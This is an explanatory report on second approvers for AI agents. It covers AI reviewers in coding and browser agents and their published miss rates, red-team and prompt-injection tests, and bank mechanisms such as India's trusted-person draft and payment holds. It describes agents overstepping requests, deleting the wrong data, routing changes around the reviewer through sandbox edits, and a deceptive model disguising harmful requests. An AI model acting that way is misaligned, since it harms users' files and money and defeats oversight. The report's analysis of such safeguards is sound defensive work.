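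When Auto-review refuses a request, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex halts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In that case, the reviewer has something like a veto over the user, although the user can still switch to another mode.

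In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests to go beyond the sandbox. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 240 times as often. OpenAI describes the snapshot as illustrative and says the reviewer generally reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200. The figures depend on how a user sets up the sandbox, and they don't show whether the 713 approvals were correct.

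The sandbox also determines which actions never reach the reviewer. A Codex agent may be able to delete files in its project folder without review, because the folder is inside the sandbox. Auto mode also allows ordinary edits there, but its reviewer blocks shell commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. This difference matters more than most for a freelancer whose only copy of a client's work is in that folder.

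Cursor combines sandboxing and lists of allowed commands with a small model that reviews actions. Gomes and McPeak found that models that did less reasoning sometimes took longer to apply the policy and then gave a worse answer. The developers also ran the same cases repeatedly, and took inconsistent results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. The reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor has made it the default for new users.

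### Browsers and purchases

The same approach has spread to agents that use a web browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes manual approval, automatic review and a mode with no checks. Automatic review is the default when the browser's side panel runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. This mode blocks actions that appear unsafe, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user about each step.

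The reviewer cannot approve purchases, because Anthropic prohibits the browser agent from making them in any mode. The agent is also barred from making other financial transactions, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files, and it needs the user's explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information on a website. A shop owner could have it compare suppliers but would have to place the order personally. This is safer than letting an AI reviewer approve payments, but it prevents the agent from doing the main job of a shopping agent.

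OpenAI's Codex reviewer can approve a visit to a new website, but the agent's requests to operate applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

### What users gain and what it costs

The clearest gain is uninterrupted work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes when it finished at 5 a.m. Anthropic says users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode deliver about 25% more such changes. Some of that difference may come from who adopts it, since heavy users of agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts.

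Even these enthusiastic customers make exceptions. The Nuro engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action himself when working on live systems. A sole trader could reasonably copy the rule about messages, because the AI reviewer may have the user's request for an email to a client but has little information about how that client will take it.

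Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves time, but the agent may skip questions that users are good at answering, such as which of two files they meant. One remedy is for the user to approve a plan first, then switch to auto mode and let the reviewer judge the individual commands.

Reviews take time and computing power. Each separate check in auto mode sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a model, and the agent waits for the reply. Reading and most editing skip this step, so the delay falls mainly on shell commands and network requests. Cursor runs its reviewer over the agent's open connection to avoid extra delay. Since August, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on individual and team plans for the reviewer's tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use. Separate checks still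 count towards usage for enterprise customers and people who pay by the token. In Chrome, automatic review uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes.

The reviewer also blocks some legitimate work. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% means it blocks one harmless action in 250, and usually the agent just tries another way. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, though that figure includes justified blocks. People whose work depends on systems the reviewer doesn't recognise will probably see more blocks. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online copies linked to it when the session began. If a web designer's agent uploads images to the designer's own cloud storage, the reviewer may block the upload as a leak.

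Users can fix this by describing their systems to the reviewer. Anthropic asks them to write in ordinary sentences, as they would for a new engineer. The description can cover where they keep code, which cloud storage and web services they use, where they hold sensitive data, and which systems are live. This takes little work for one person with a single website, but much more for a freelancer with access to ten clients' systems.

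Claude Code can draft the description from the project's files and the addresses in recent commands. The user must accept or reject the draft as a whole and can edit it afterwards. A lone user is then again approving something the agent wrote, and an overly generous entry will affect every later review. If the user instead edits the settings by hand and leaves out one short marker, a new list replaces the built-in rules instead of adding to them. In the list of absolute prohibitions, that would remove the ban on sending private data outside.

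Anthropic's auto mode ignores reviewer rules stored in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that permit its own attack. OpenAI advises Codex users to adjust the sandbox before changing the reviewer's policy. A user who keeps getting requests about one harmless folder should add that folder to the sandbox and avoid broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, that would let the agent bypass review.

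## How reliable and how independent is an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Stricter instructions usually lower the miss rate and raise the false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests of auto mode, a slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real oversteps.

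Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks may be mistaken, because harmful actions are rare. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A user who looked through the blocked actions would find that five in six were harmless, and might start approving retries without reading them.

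### The published tests

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell AI reviewers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reports by far the highest miss rate.

| Who ran the test | Harmful cases | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real oversteps by agents its staff were using | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
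| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 5.7% | As above |
| OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues), April 2026 | Synthetic oversteps | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, published August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Anthropic and a research vendor, published August 2026 | 1,053 prompts showing a clearly dangerous command | 11% | Not measured |
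| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% of 111 safe actions |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is the most relevant of the company figures because the agents really did overstep while trying to help. But it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They exclude oversteps that nobody noticed, which a reviewer would probably find harder to catch too.

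OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Its reviewer caught 90.3% of the oversteps. It also caught 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code or leak data, but this fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block. Researchers often agreed, but a freelancer with only one copy of a client's files might not. The 0.9% false-alarm rate counts a refusal as wrong if the user approved the action. Since people approve nearly everything, some of those refusals may have been correct.

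Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and shared the attacks that worked. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code project was public. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the reviewer improved in general rather than just learning to recognise the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, where agents rarely do anything so malicious.

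Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the test is very weak evidence of what the reviewer added. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

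None of these tests measures how often users are harmed. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. The 2.4% counts sessions, and only those that safety systems had already flagged, so it isn't a miss rate, but it does show that serious harm still gets past the reviewer in real work.

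### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is clear, but the request often leaves some doubt about which items it covers, and the system contains similar items that the agent must leave alone. The agent attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 were to items outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

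The reviewer missed unsafe actions partly because many of the actions never reached it. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812, and the agent picks a job for ticket 4819. If the agent types a cancel command, the reviewer sees it and may block it. If the agent can't find the program that cancels jobs, it may open the file that lists them and delete the entry. That edit skips review because the file is inside the project folder, where a programmer can usually inspect and reverse changes later. The agents made 93 such edits, and the 51 that were unsafe all count as misses.

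Leaving those edits out lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, since the reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it saw. The remaining difference from Anthropic's 17% comes largely from the kind of task. A command that overwrites a project's shared history looks dangerous in itself, but cancelling the wrong job takes the same command as cancelling the right one. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need to know which jobs exist and who owns them, and auto mode hides the results of the agent's searches from it. The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it saw, so it wasn't simply too lenient.

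Ji and colleagues found no clear trend in auto mode's miss rate as requests became more explicit. The rate was 80.8% for the most explicit wording and 87.8% for the vaguest, but it was lowest for wording in between. Auto mode caught more when an action affected many items at once, although the mix of tasks explains part of that. Overall, agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely under auto mode and 29.7% with no approval.

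The paper says that its figure and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable. The study used one model, simulated systems and the version of auto mode available in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. Requests for new website features will rarely create this kind of ambiguity, but a shop owner who asks an agent to "clear out last season's products" may create it every week. If the product list is a file in the project folder, the reviewer may never see the change.

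### Effects that the command doesn't show

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another outside test, looked at commands whose effects aren't clear from their text. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. It may delete files that the computer can rebuild in one folder and the only copy of the source code in another.

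The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they tested auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. On 682 coding tasks with a built-in danger, harm occurred in 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The reviewer's effect looks modest in both comparisons, but it is uncertain because the runs without approval also used different software around the agent.

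Their remedy, called Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewer a report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the earlier state. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewer model, this cut harm on the hidden-danger tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. In the researchers' own software, a reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that used identical commands when it lacked the report, and 1.0% when it had it. The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-danger tasks, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the size of the change suggests that a reviewer often needs better evidence more than stricter rules. The method doesn't work for sending emails or payments, because the software can't undo them.

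An AI reviewer is also much worse at judging whether work is correct than whether a command is dangerous. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on judging finished code, half of it wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The wrong code was hard to spot, since an agent had already submitted it as finished. But a colleague who approves a payment is partly there to notice a wrong amount, and these results give little reason to expect an AI reviewer to catch that kind of error.

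The user can try the result and report whether it works, which is information the models lacked. When the researchers told agents only that their last piece of work had failed, and allowed one repair each time, the share of 20-step projects that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59%.

### What a human check adds

The experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to compare a person's mistakes with an AI reviewer's. Anthropic reported that testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer blocked, which leaves 137 that both rejected, and that testers refused 6 commands the reviewer allowed.

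| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands. Requiring consent from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the AI reviewer alone.

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the reviewer's 116 misses, or about 16 instead of 6. The combined catch rate would have been 90.5%, so the overlap in mistakes lowered it by less than one percentage point. The testers' inattention lowered it far more. If they had refused 60% of the dangerous commands, independently of the reviewer, the combined rate would have been about 96%. Yan's participants blocked about that share of overreach.

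The table can't show why the mistakes overlap. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others, and even two checkers who think quite differently would both find those harder. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used, so the result may depend on a few of them. Nobody in the experiment worked with both checks, and a person who knows that an AI has already approved an action may look at it even less carefully.

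### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A second AI reviewer avoids the problem of tired users, but its value depends on whether the two models miss the same oversteps. If each misses 17% of oversteps independently, about 3% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing new and may add false alarms.

Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after controlling for a shared developer, so using the two best models may not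 provide much independence.

The overlap also makes models poor judges of one another. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it marks that answer correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one case, an Alibaba model marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Meta model.

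Two more recent papers support this, but both have weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate how similarly the models think, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some confident errors on difficult science questions, but its sample had only 46 questions.

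Cuadron and Gupta's study used current models and coding projects that are closer to what agents do. All ten models completed 16% of the 280 projects on their first attempt, and all ten failed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one project would be expected in either group. Some projects are harder than others, but the overlap still matters to the user because a second model is most likely to fail where the first one did.

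These studies measured answers, forecasts and code, not decisions to allow or block an agent's actions. Their results make it unsafe to assume that two AI reviewers are independent, but they don't show how much the reviewers' errors would overlap.

A model also tends to be more lenient when it checks an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions in different settings. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation.

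Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate call to a model, which should avoid most of this bias. Asking the agent "are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't avoid it. Pasting the proposed action into a new conversation is a better check, although the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### A reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer from another company finds different mistakes. A Claude model wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

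Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, regardless of which company made it. Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 29 pieces. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to find the same errors. Claude found 56 in its single review and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if their successes had been independent, together they would have found about 96 instead of 85. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own company's work.

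The study is small, Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the original output, and an automatic method decided which errors each review had found. The study still supports trying a second company's model on occasional important work, if that model is strong. The user would have to pay for another service and share the material with it. Using a different company's model also doesn't help when both models lack the same information. In the test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, and most of the hidden harm still got through.

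### The provider's interest

The best second approver has no stake in whether the action goes ahead, but the company that runs the AI reviewer usually does. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to make it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and an agent that keeps running generally uses more of the company's service than one that waits for its user. False alarms annoy customers immediately, whereas a customer may not notice a miss for weeks, or may blame the agent rather than the reviewer. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to accept more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

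Auto mode's slower check is one such trade. It may be the right one for most people, because the quick check alone would block about one harmless action in twelve, and they would soon switch it off. Anthropic chose the same balance for everyone, though a freelancer working on a client's live system might prefer the quick check alone.

The provider has conflicting interests. It would lose customers after a well-publicised disaster, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17% figure. But the same company builds the agent, sets the reviewer's strictness and chooses which tests to publish or commission. Independent tests, such as those by Ji and colleagues, are therefore valuable even when their tasks are unusually hard.

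Both companies say that their reviewers offer no guarantee. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, and when it later made auto mode the default, it wrote that the mode "does not eliminate risk". Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that attackers can sometimes mislead it. They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Willison responded to Anthropic's results by looking for ways to work with agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

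## Can someone outside the account act as the second person?

A friend or relative can refuse a payment without working in the business. They don't share an AI provider's commercial interest, and a fraudster who has deceived the owner usually hasn't deceived them too. On 23 November 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), published draft rules that would let bank customers name such a trusted person, whose consent some transfers would need. The draft is open for comment until 14 December 2026. If RBI adopts it, banks must offer this option from 1 July 2027, so nobody yet knows how many people would use it or how much fraud it would stop. The rules are meant to protect people from fraud, but they would apply equally to a transfer that an agent orders from the customer's account.

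### The Indian draft

*RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) describes the procedure, which is voluntary. The customer names an adult as a trusted person, who must agree, and sets the amount above which a transfer needs that person's consent. The bank checks the person's identity and contact details, and the arrangement takes effect after a 24-hour wait. When the customer orders a transfer above the threshold, the bank sends the trusted person the amount, the recipient and any note with the payment. The trusted person then has one hour to answer. If they refuse or don't reply, the bank rejects the transfer.

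The trusted person cannot start a transaction or see the account's balance, deposits or investments. According to Mint, they also take on no liability for approving or refusing a payment. The lack of liability makes it easier to ask a neighbour, but it gives the neighbour less reason to be careful than they would have under the payment card industry's definition of dual control, which makes both parties equally responsible.

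The trusted person's mobile number must differ from the customer's, so an agent that can read the customer's text messages won't see the request. Any change to the person or the threshold requires authentication and another 24-hour wait, so a hijacked agent also couldn't remove the trusted person and pay a minute later. The bank must notify the outgoing person before a removal takes effect. A warning about a higher threshold would be just as useful, because raising it far enough has the same effect as removing the person.

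The draft exempts payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, as well as all payments to merchants and recurring payments that the customer has already authorised. A shopping agent's purchases would therefore not need the trusted person's approval. UPI carried 86.7% of recorded payments by number in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Can a trusted family member stop you from losing your life savings*. Its share of large transfers is smaller, but an agent whose transfer is refused could try UPI instead. The owner could prevent this with other controls in the draft, which let customers limit or disable a payment channel.

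That leaves mainly bank transfers outside UPI, such as a large payment to a supplier's account. An agent could still stay under a ₹50,000 threshold by making two payments of ₹40,000. The mechanism also covers only individual accounts and certain joint accounts, so a sole trader with a separate business account would need to ask the bank whether it qualifies.

### From April to November

The first version, in RBI's April 2026 discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, would have required a trusted person for everyone aged 70 or over and for people with disabilities, and made one optional for other individuals. Customers in the required groups could still have opted out 24 hours after asking to, once the bank had explained the risks.

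The April threshold was ₹50,000, or between $500 and $600. Transfers above that amount account for nearly 92% of the money lost in reported frauds. The figure doesn't show how much of that loss requiring a trusted person's approval would prevent, since fraudsters could ask for smaller sums and some trusted people would approve the fraudulent payments.

RBI mainly argued that an independent person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder. It did not test this in a trial, but the reasoning is strong for some scams. In a "digital arrest", for example, criminals pose as police officers and threaten the victim with arrest. Business Today reports that such scams made up nearly 8% of India's cyber fraud losses over six years. A message to the victim's daughter gives her a chance to ring and ask what is going on. The criminals may coach the victim to lie to her, but then they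 have to deceive her too.

Bankers worried about delay. In The Telegraph's *Speed-safety tightrope*, one said that an older customer might be paying at a hospital while the son or daughter they had named was unavailable. The April paper already exempted payments to merchants, which would probably include most hospital bills, so a transfer to a relative who is paying the hospital would be a better example.

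The November draft made the mechanism voluntary for everyone, let customers choose their own threshold and added the one-hour deadline. It also extended the UPI exemption, which in April covered payments to merchants but not ordinary transfers between people. RBI dropped a separate proposal to hold transfers for one hour and then send them unless the payer cancelled.

Making the mechanism voluntary lets customers keep relatives out of their finances, but people who think they could never fall for a scam probably won't sign up. Those who do sign up decide calmly, before any fraudster calls, and the 24-hour wait makes that decision hard to undo in the middle of a scam.

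### Trusted contacts cannot refuse a payment

Irish banks and US brokerages also let customers name a trusted contact, but that person can't stop a transaction. Irish customers may do this under the Consumer Protection Code 2025. Avant Money's *Trusted Contact Person (TCP) Consent Form* says the lender may call the contact if it suspects financial abuse or keeps having trouble reaching the customer. AIB's *What is a Trusted Contact Person?* says the contact has no authority over the account.

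A trusted contact can still help. If a bank becomes suspicious and rings a customer's son, he may know that his mother is on the phone to a stranger. But the bank has to become suspicious first, and an agent that pays a forged invoice for a normal amount may give it no reason to be. Under the Indian draft, by contrast, the size of the transfer alone would trigger the request.

A solo business may not be able to name even a trusted contact. Bank of Ireland's *Nominating a Trusted Contact Person* restricts its form to people acting outside their trade or profession, and the bank won't use the form to contact anyone about a business account.

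FINRA oversees US brokerages. Its rule *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, but a customer can open an account without giving one. The firm may tell the contact about the account to address possible financial exploitation, or to check the customer's health or contact details.

The firm has the power to stop money. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets it place a temporary hold when it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. The hold lasts up to 15 business days unless the firm or an authority extends it. The firm has up to two business days to notify the contact, so the contact may not hear about the hold until after it has begun. The rule does not cover a healthy 40-year-old whose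 agent goes wrong.

### Bookkeepers, clients and co-signers

An outside bookkeeper could be a better-informed second approver than a relative. If the owner's bank offers dual control and accepts someone from outside the business as the second user, the owner's agent could prepare payments and the bookkeeper could release them with a separate login. The bookkeeper can compare an invoice with earlier ones from the same supplier and notice that the account number has changed. Hiring a bookkeeper for this costs money, and they are usually available only during office hours. Their login should let them release payments but not create them, so that one outsider can't do both.

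A freelance programmer's client may be the natural second approver. Code-hosting services such as GitHub can require someone other than the author to approve a change before it enters the main version of a project. The client has a strong interest in keeping the live system working, though a client who can't read code would add little judgement. The rule also protects only what passes through the code-hosting service, so it wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its deletion command straight to the cloud provider.

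Some cryptocurrency wallets need signatures from several keys to make a payment. In a two-of-three wallet, the owner might keep one key on a laptop, give another to a friend and lock the third in a safe. An agent with access to the laptop can propose a payment but can't complete it alone. If the friend doesn't answer, the payment waits until the owner fetches the key from the safe. The protection is lost if the owner stores two keys on the laptop. Other wallets have "guardians", but they usually help an owner who has lost a key regain access, so naming one doesn't necessarily add a check on payments.

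App stores let a parent use another phone to approve a child's request to buy an app. This form of outside approval covers only purchases in that store and is designed for a parent and child, so it is of little use to an adult whose agent pays suppliers or edits files.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex show their approval prompts to the person running the agent. AWS's design for human approval uses a separate application to ask the reviewer for a decision, so it could send the request to an outsider. A freelancer who can build this could have a colleague approve deletions on a client's server. The colleague would need to see what the command would delete, since someone outside the project is even less likely than the user to be able to judge a command from its text alone.

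### What the arrangement costs

The owner gives up some privacy. Under the Indian draft, a trusted person learns the amount and recipient of every transfer above the threshold, which might reveal a payment to a divorce lawyer or the name of a confidential client. Raising the threshold exposes fewer transfers but also protects fewer of them. An Irish trusted contact has no power over payments but may learn more about the customer, because AIB's nomination form lets the bank discuss confidential information with the contact.

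The trusted person may also abuse the role. Under the Indian draft they cannot take money from the account, but a controlling husband could repeatedly refuse his wife's transfers. She could remove him after 24 hours, but the bank would warn him first. That warning helps protect customers from fraudsters, but it could expose her to pressure at home. FINRA lets a firm withhold notice of a hold from a trusted contact it suspects of exploitation, and Indian banks would need similar discretion over this warning.

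A more common problem may be a trusted person who approves everything. Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts, and a busy brother might do the same. He would see far fewer requests, perhaps three a month instead of dozens a day, so fatigue should matter less. But he knows little about the business, so he can't tell from "₹80,000 to Sharma Textiles" whether the shop owes that amount. His approval is a much better check if he rings the owner and asks, particularly when the recipient is new. The call could also alert the owner to a payment the agent initiated without being told to.

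### When the trusted person is asleep

Suppose Asha runs a fabric shop and has named her brother, a nurse on night shifts, as her trusted person. At 2 p.m. her agent orders a transfer of ₹80,000 to a supplier. Her brother is asleep and doesn't see the message.

If the default is refusal, as in the Indian draft, the bank rejects the transfer at 3 p.m. If the invoice is genuine, Asha sends the payment again at 7 p.m., when her brother is awake, and the cloth arrives a day late. If the invoice is forged, she still has her money. If the default is release, the bank pays at 3 p.m. either way. A genuine supplier is paid without delay, but a forger gets ₹80,000 that Asha may never recover.

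Whether it is cheaper to refuse or release unanswered transfers by default depends on how often they are fraudulent and how much a delay costs. Suppose a delay costs Asha ₹500 and she recovers nothing from a fraud. If one unanswered transfer in 161 is fraudulent, the two rules cost the same, because refusal costs her ₹500 on each of the 160 genuine transfers, or ₹80,000 in total, and release loses her ₹80,000 on the one fraud. Refusal is cheaper if fraud is more common than that. If each delay costs ₹8,000 because she loses a sale, the break-even point is one in 11, and release by default may be the better choice.

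Fraudsters can shift these odds if transfers go through when Asha's brother doesn't reply. A criminal who learns when he sleeps will send the forged invoice then, so frauds will make up a larger share of the unanswered transfers. The criminal gains nothing from this timing if unanswered transfers are cancelled.

Asha can avoid most of the delay by having the agent prepare large transfers during the day and submit them at 7 p.m. A second trusted person would help with urgent payments, if her bank allowed one. The agent shouldn't resubmit rejected transfers by itself, because her brother might approve one just to stop the requests. The bank should tell Asha whether her brother refused or didn't answer, somewhere the agent can't hide the message. If he didn't answer, she can try again in the evening, but if he refused, she should ring him before she sends any money.

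## When does a delay before execution help?

A hold is a set delay between an instruction and its execution. The action usually goes ahead at the end unless someone cancels it, whereas under the Indian draft the bank rejects Asha's transfer if her brother sleeps through the request. A hold doesn't require a second person, and the owner doesn't have to do anything when the payment is right. The delay gives the owner time to notice a payment they didn't order or to change their mind about one they ordered.

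Cancelling a payment before it is sent is worth much more than trying to recover it afterwards. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study of authorised push payment fraud for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that the firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for reimbursement.

### What has to happen during the delay

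Suppose an agent orders a payment on a forged invoice at 11 p.m. and the bank holds it for an hour. The owner is asleep, so the money still leaves at midnight. A payment hold that nobody reviews only delays the loss, along with every genuine payment.

The owner therefore has to hear about the payment in time, through a channel the agent can't interfere with. An email won't do if the agent manages the inbox, as the shop owner's agent did. The hold also has to last longer than the owner usually goes without checking messages. Twelve hours is enough for someone who looks at their phone every morning and evening, but not for someone who switches it off for the weekend.

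The message should contain something the owner can judge, such as "first payment to this account" or "the account number differs from last month's". The bank should take these details from the transaction and its own records rather than from a note the agent attached, because a hijacked agent can label a fraudulent payment "March rent".

Cancelling must be easy and must not depend on the agent. An owner who has to wait on hold may run out of time. Cancelling one payment doesn't prevent a hijacked agent from ordering another. India's November draft includes a "stop switch" that blocks further payments from the account until the customer turns it off.

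A hold works only if all these steps do. If the owner reads 90% of the notices in time and recognises 60% of the bad payments in them, roughly the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked, the hold stops 54% of bad payments. If the owner recognises only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, it stops about 12%. A hold lets the owner read the day's payments together at a convenient time instead of stopping work for each one, but it can't make a careless owner read them carefully.

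"Undo send" in email delays a message only briefly, up to 30 seconds in Gmail. That helps someone who notices a wrong address just after clicking, but it is of little use when an agent sends the message while its user is at lunch. Holding the agent's messages in an outbox until five o'clock would give the user time to review them, provided the agent couldn't release them itself.

Some deceptions last longer than any practical delay. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. A one-day delay would help such a victim only if someone used the time to give them new information.

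### India's one-hour proposal

RBI's April 2026 discussion paper also proposed a nationwide hold on ordinary customers' transfers. It would have applied to transfers of ₹10,000 or more, a little over $100, by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships. The payer's bank would provisionally debit the account and wait an hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. If the bank found the payment unusual, it could explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm.

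Asha could have stopped her agent's 2 p.m. transfer herself, but if she had been serving customers and missed the message, the bank would have sent the money at 3 p.m. The proposal clearly covered business accounts like hers, though, and she wouldn't have needed to find a trusted person.

RBI chose the threshold using reports to India's cybercrime portal. Transactions above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported frauds by number and 98.5% by value. Reported losses rose from ₹551 crore (₹5.5 billion) in 2021 to ₹22,931 crore in 2025. The hold would have covered the transactions above ₹10,000, but RBI gave no estimate of how many victims would have cancelled within the hour.

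The same data suggest that the threshold could have been much higher. Raising it to ₹50,000, the threshold for trusted-person approval, would have reduced coverage by less than 7 percentage points and avoided delaying everyone who sends a relative ₹20,000. A threshold on the daily total for each payee would be harder to evade by splitting payments than one on each transfer.

Like the April version of the trusted-person mechanism, the hold exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. RBI reasoned that banks and payment companies check merchants before signing them up, and that payment networks usually offer a way to dispute a merchant's charge. Transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard.

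Payers could also have skipped the hold for an urgent transfer, or whitelisted a payee so that later payments to them went through at once. RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might talk victims into doing this. The other drawbacks it listed were the cost of changing bank systems, the conflict with a payment network built for speed, and confusion among customers who would see some transfers arrive at once and others an hour later.

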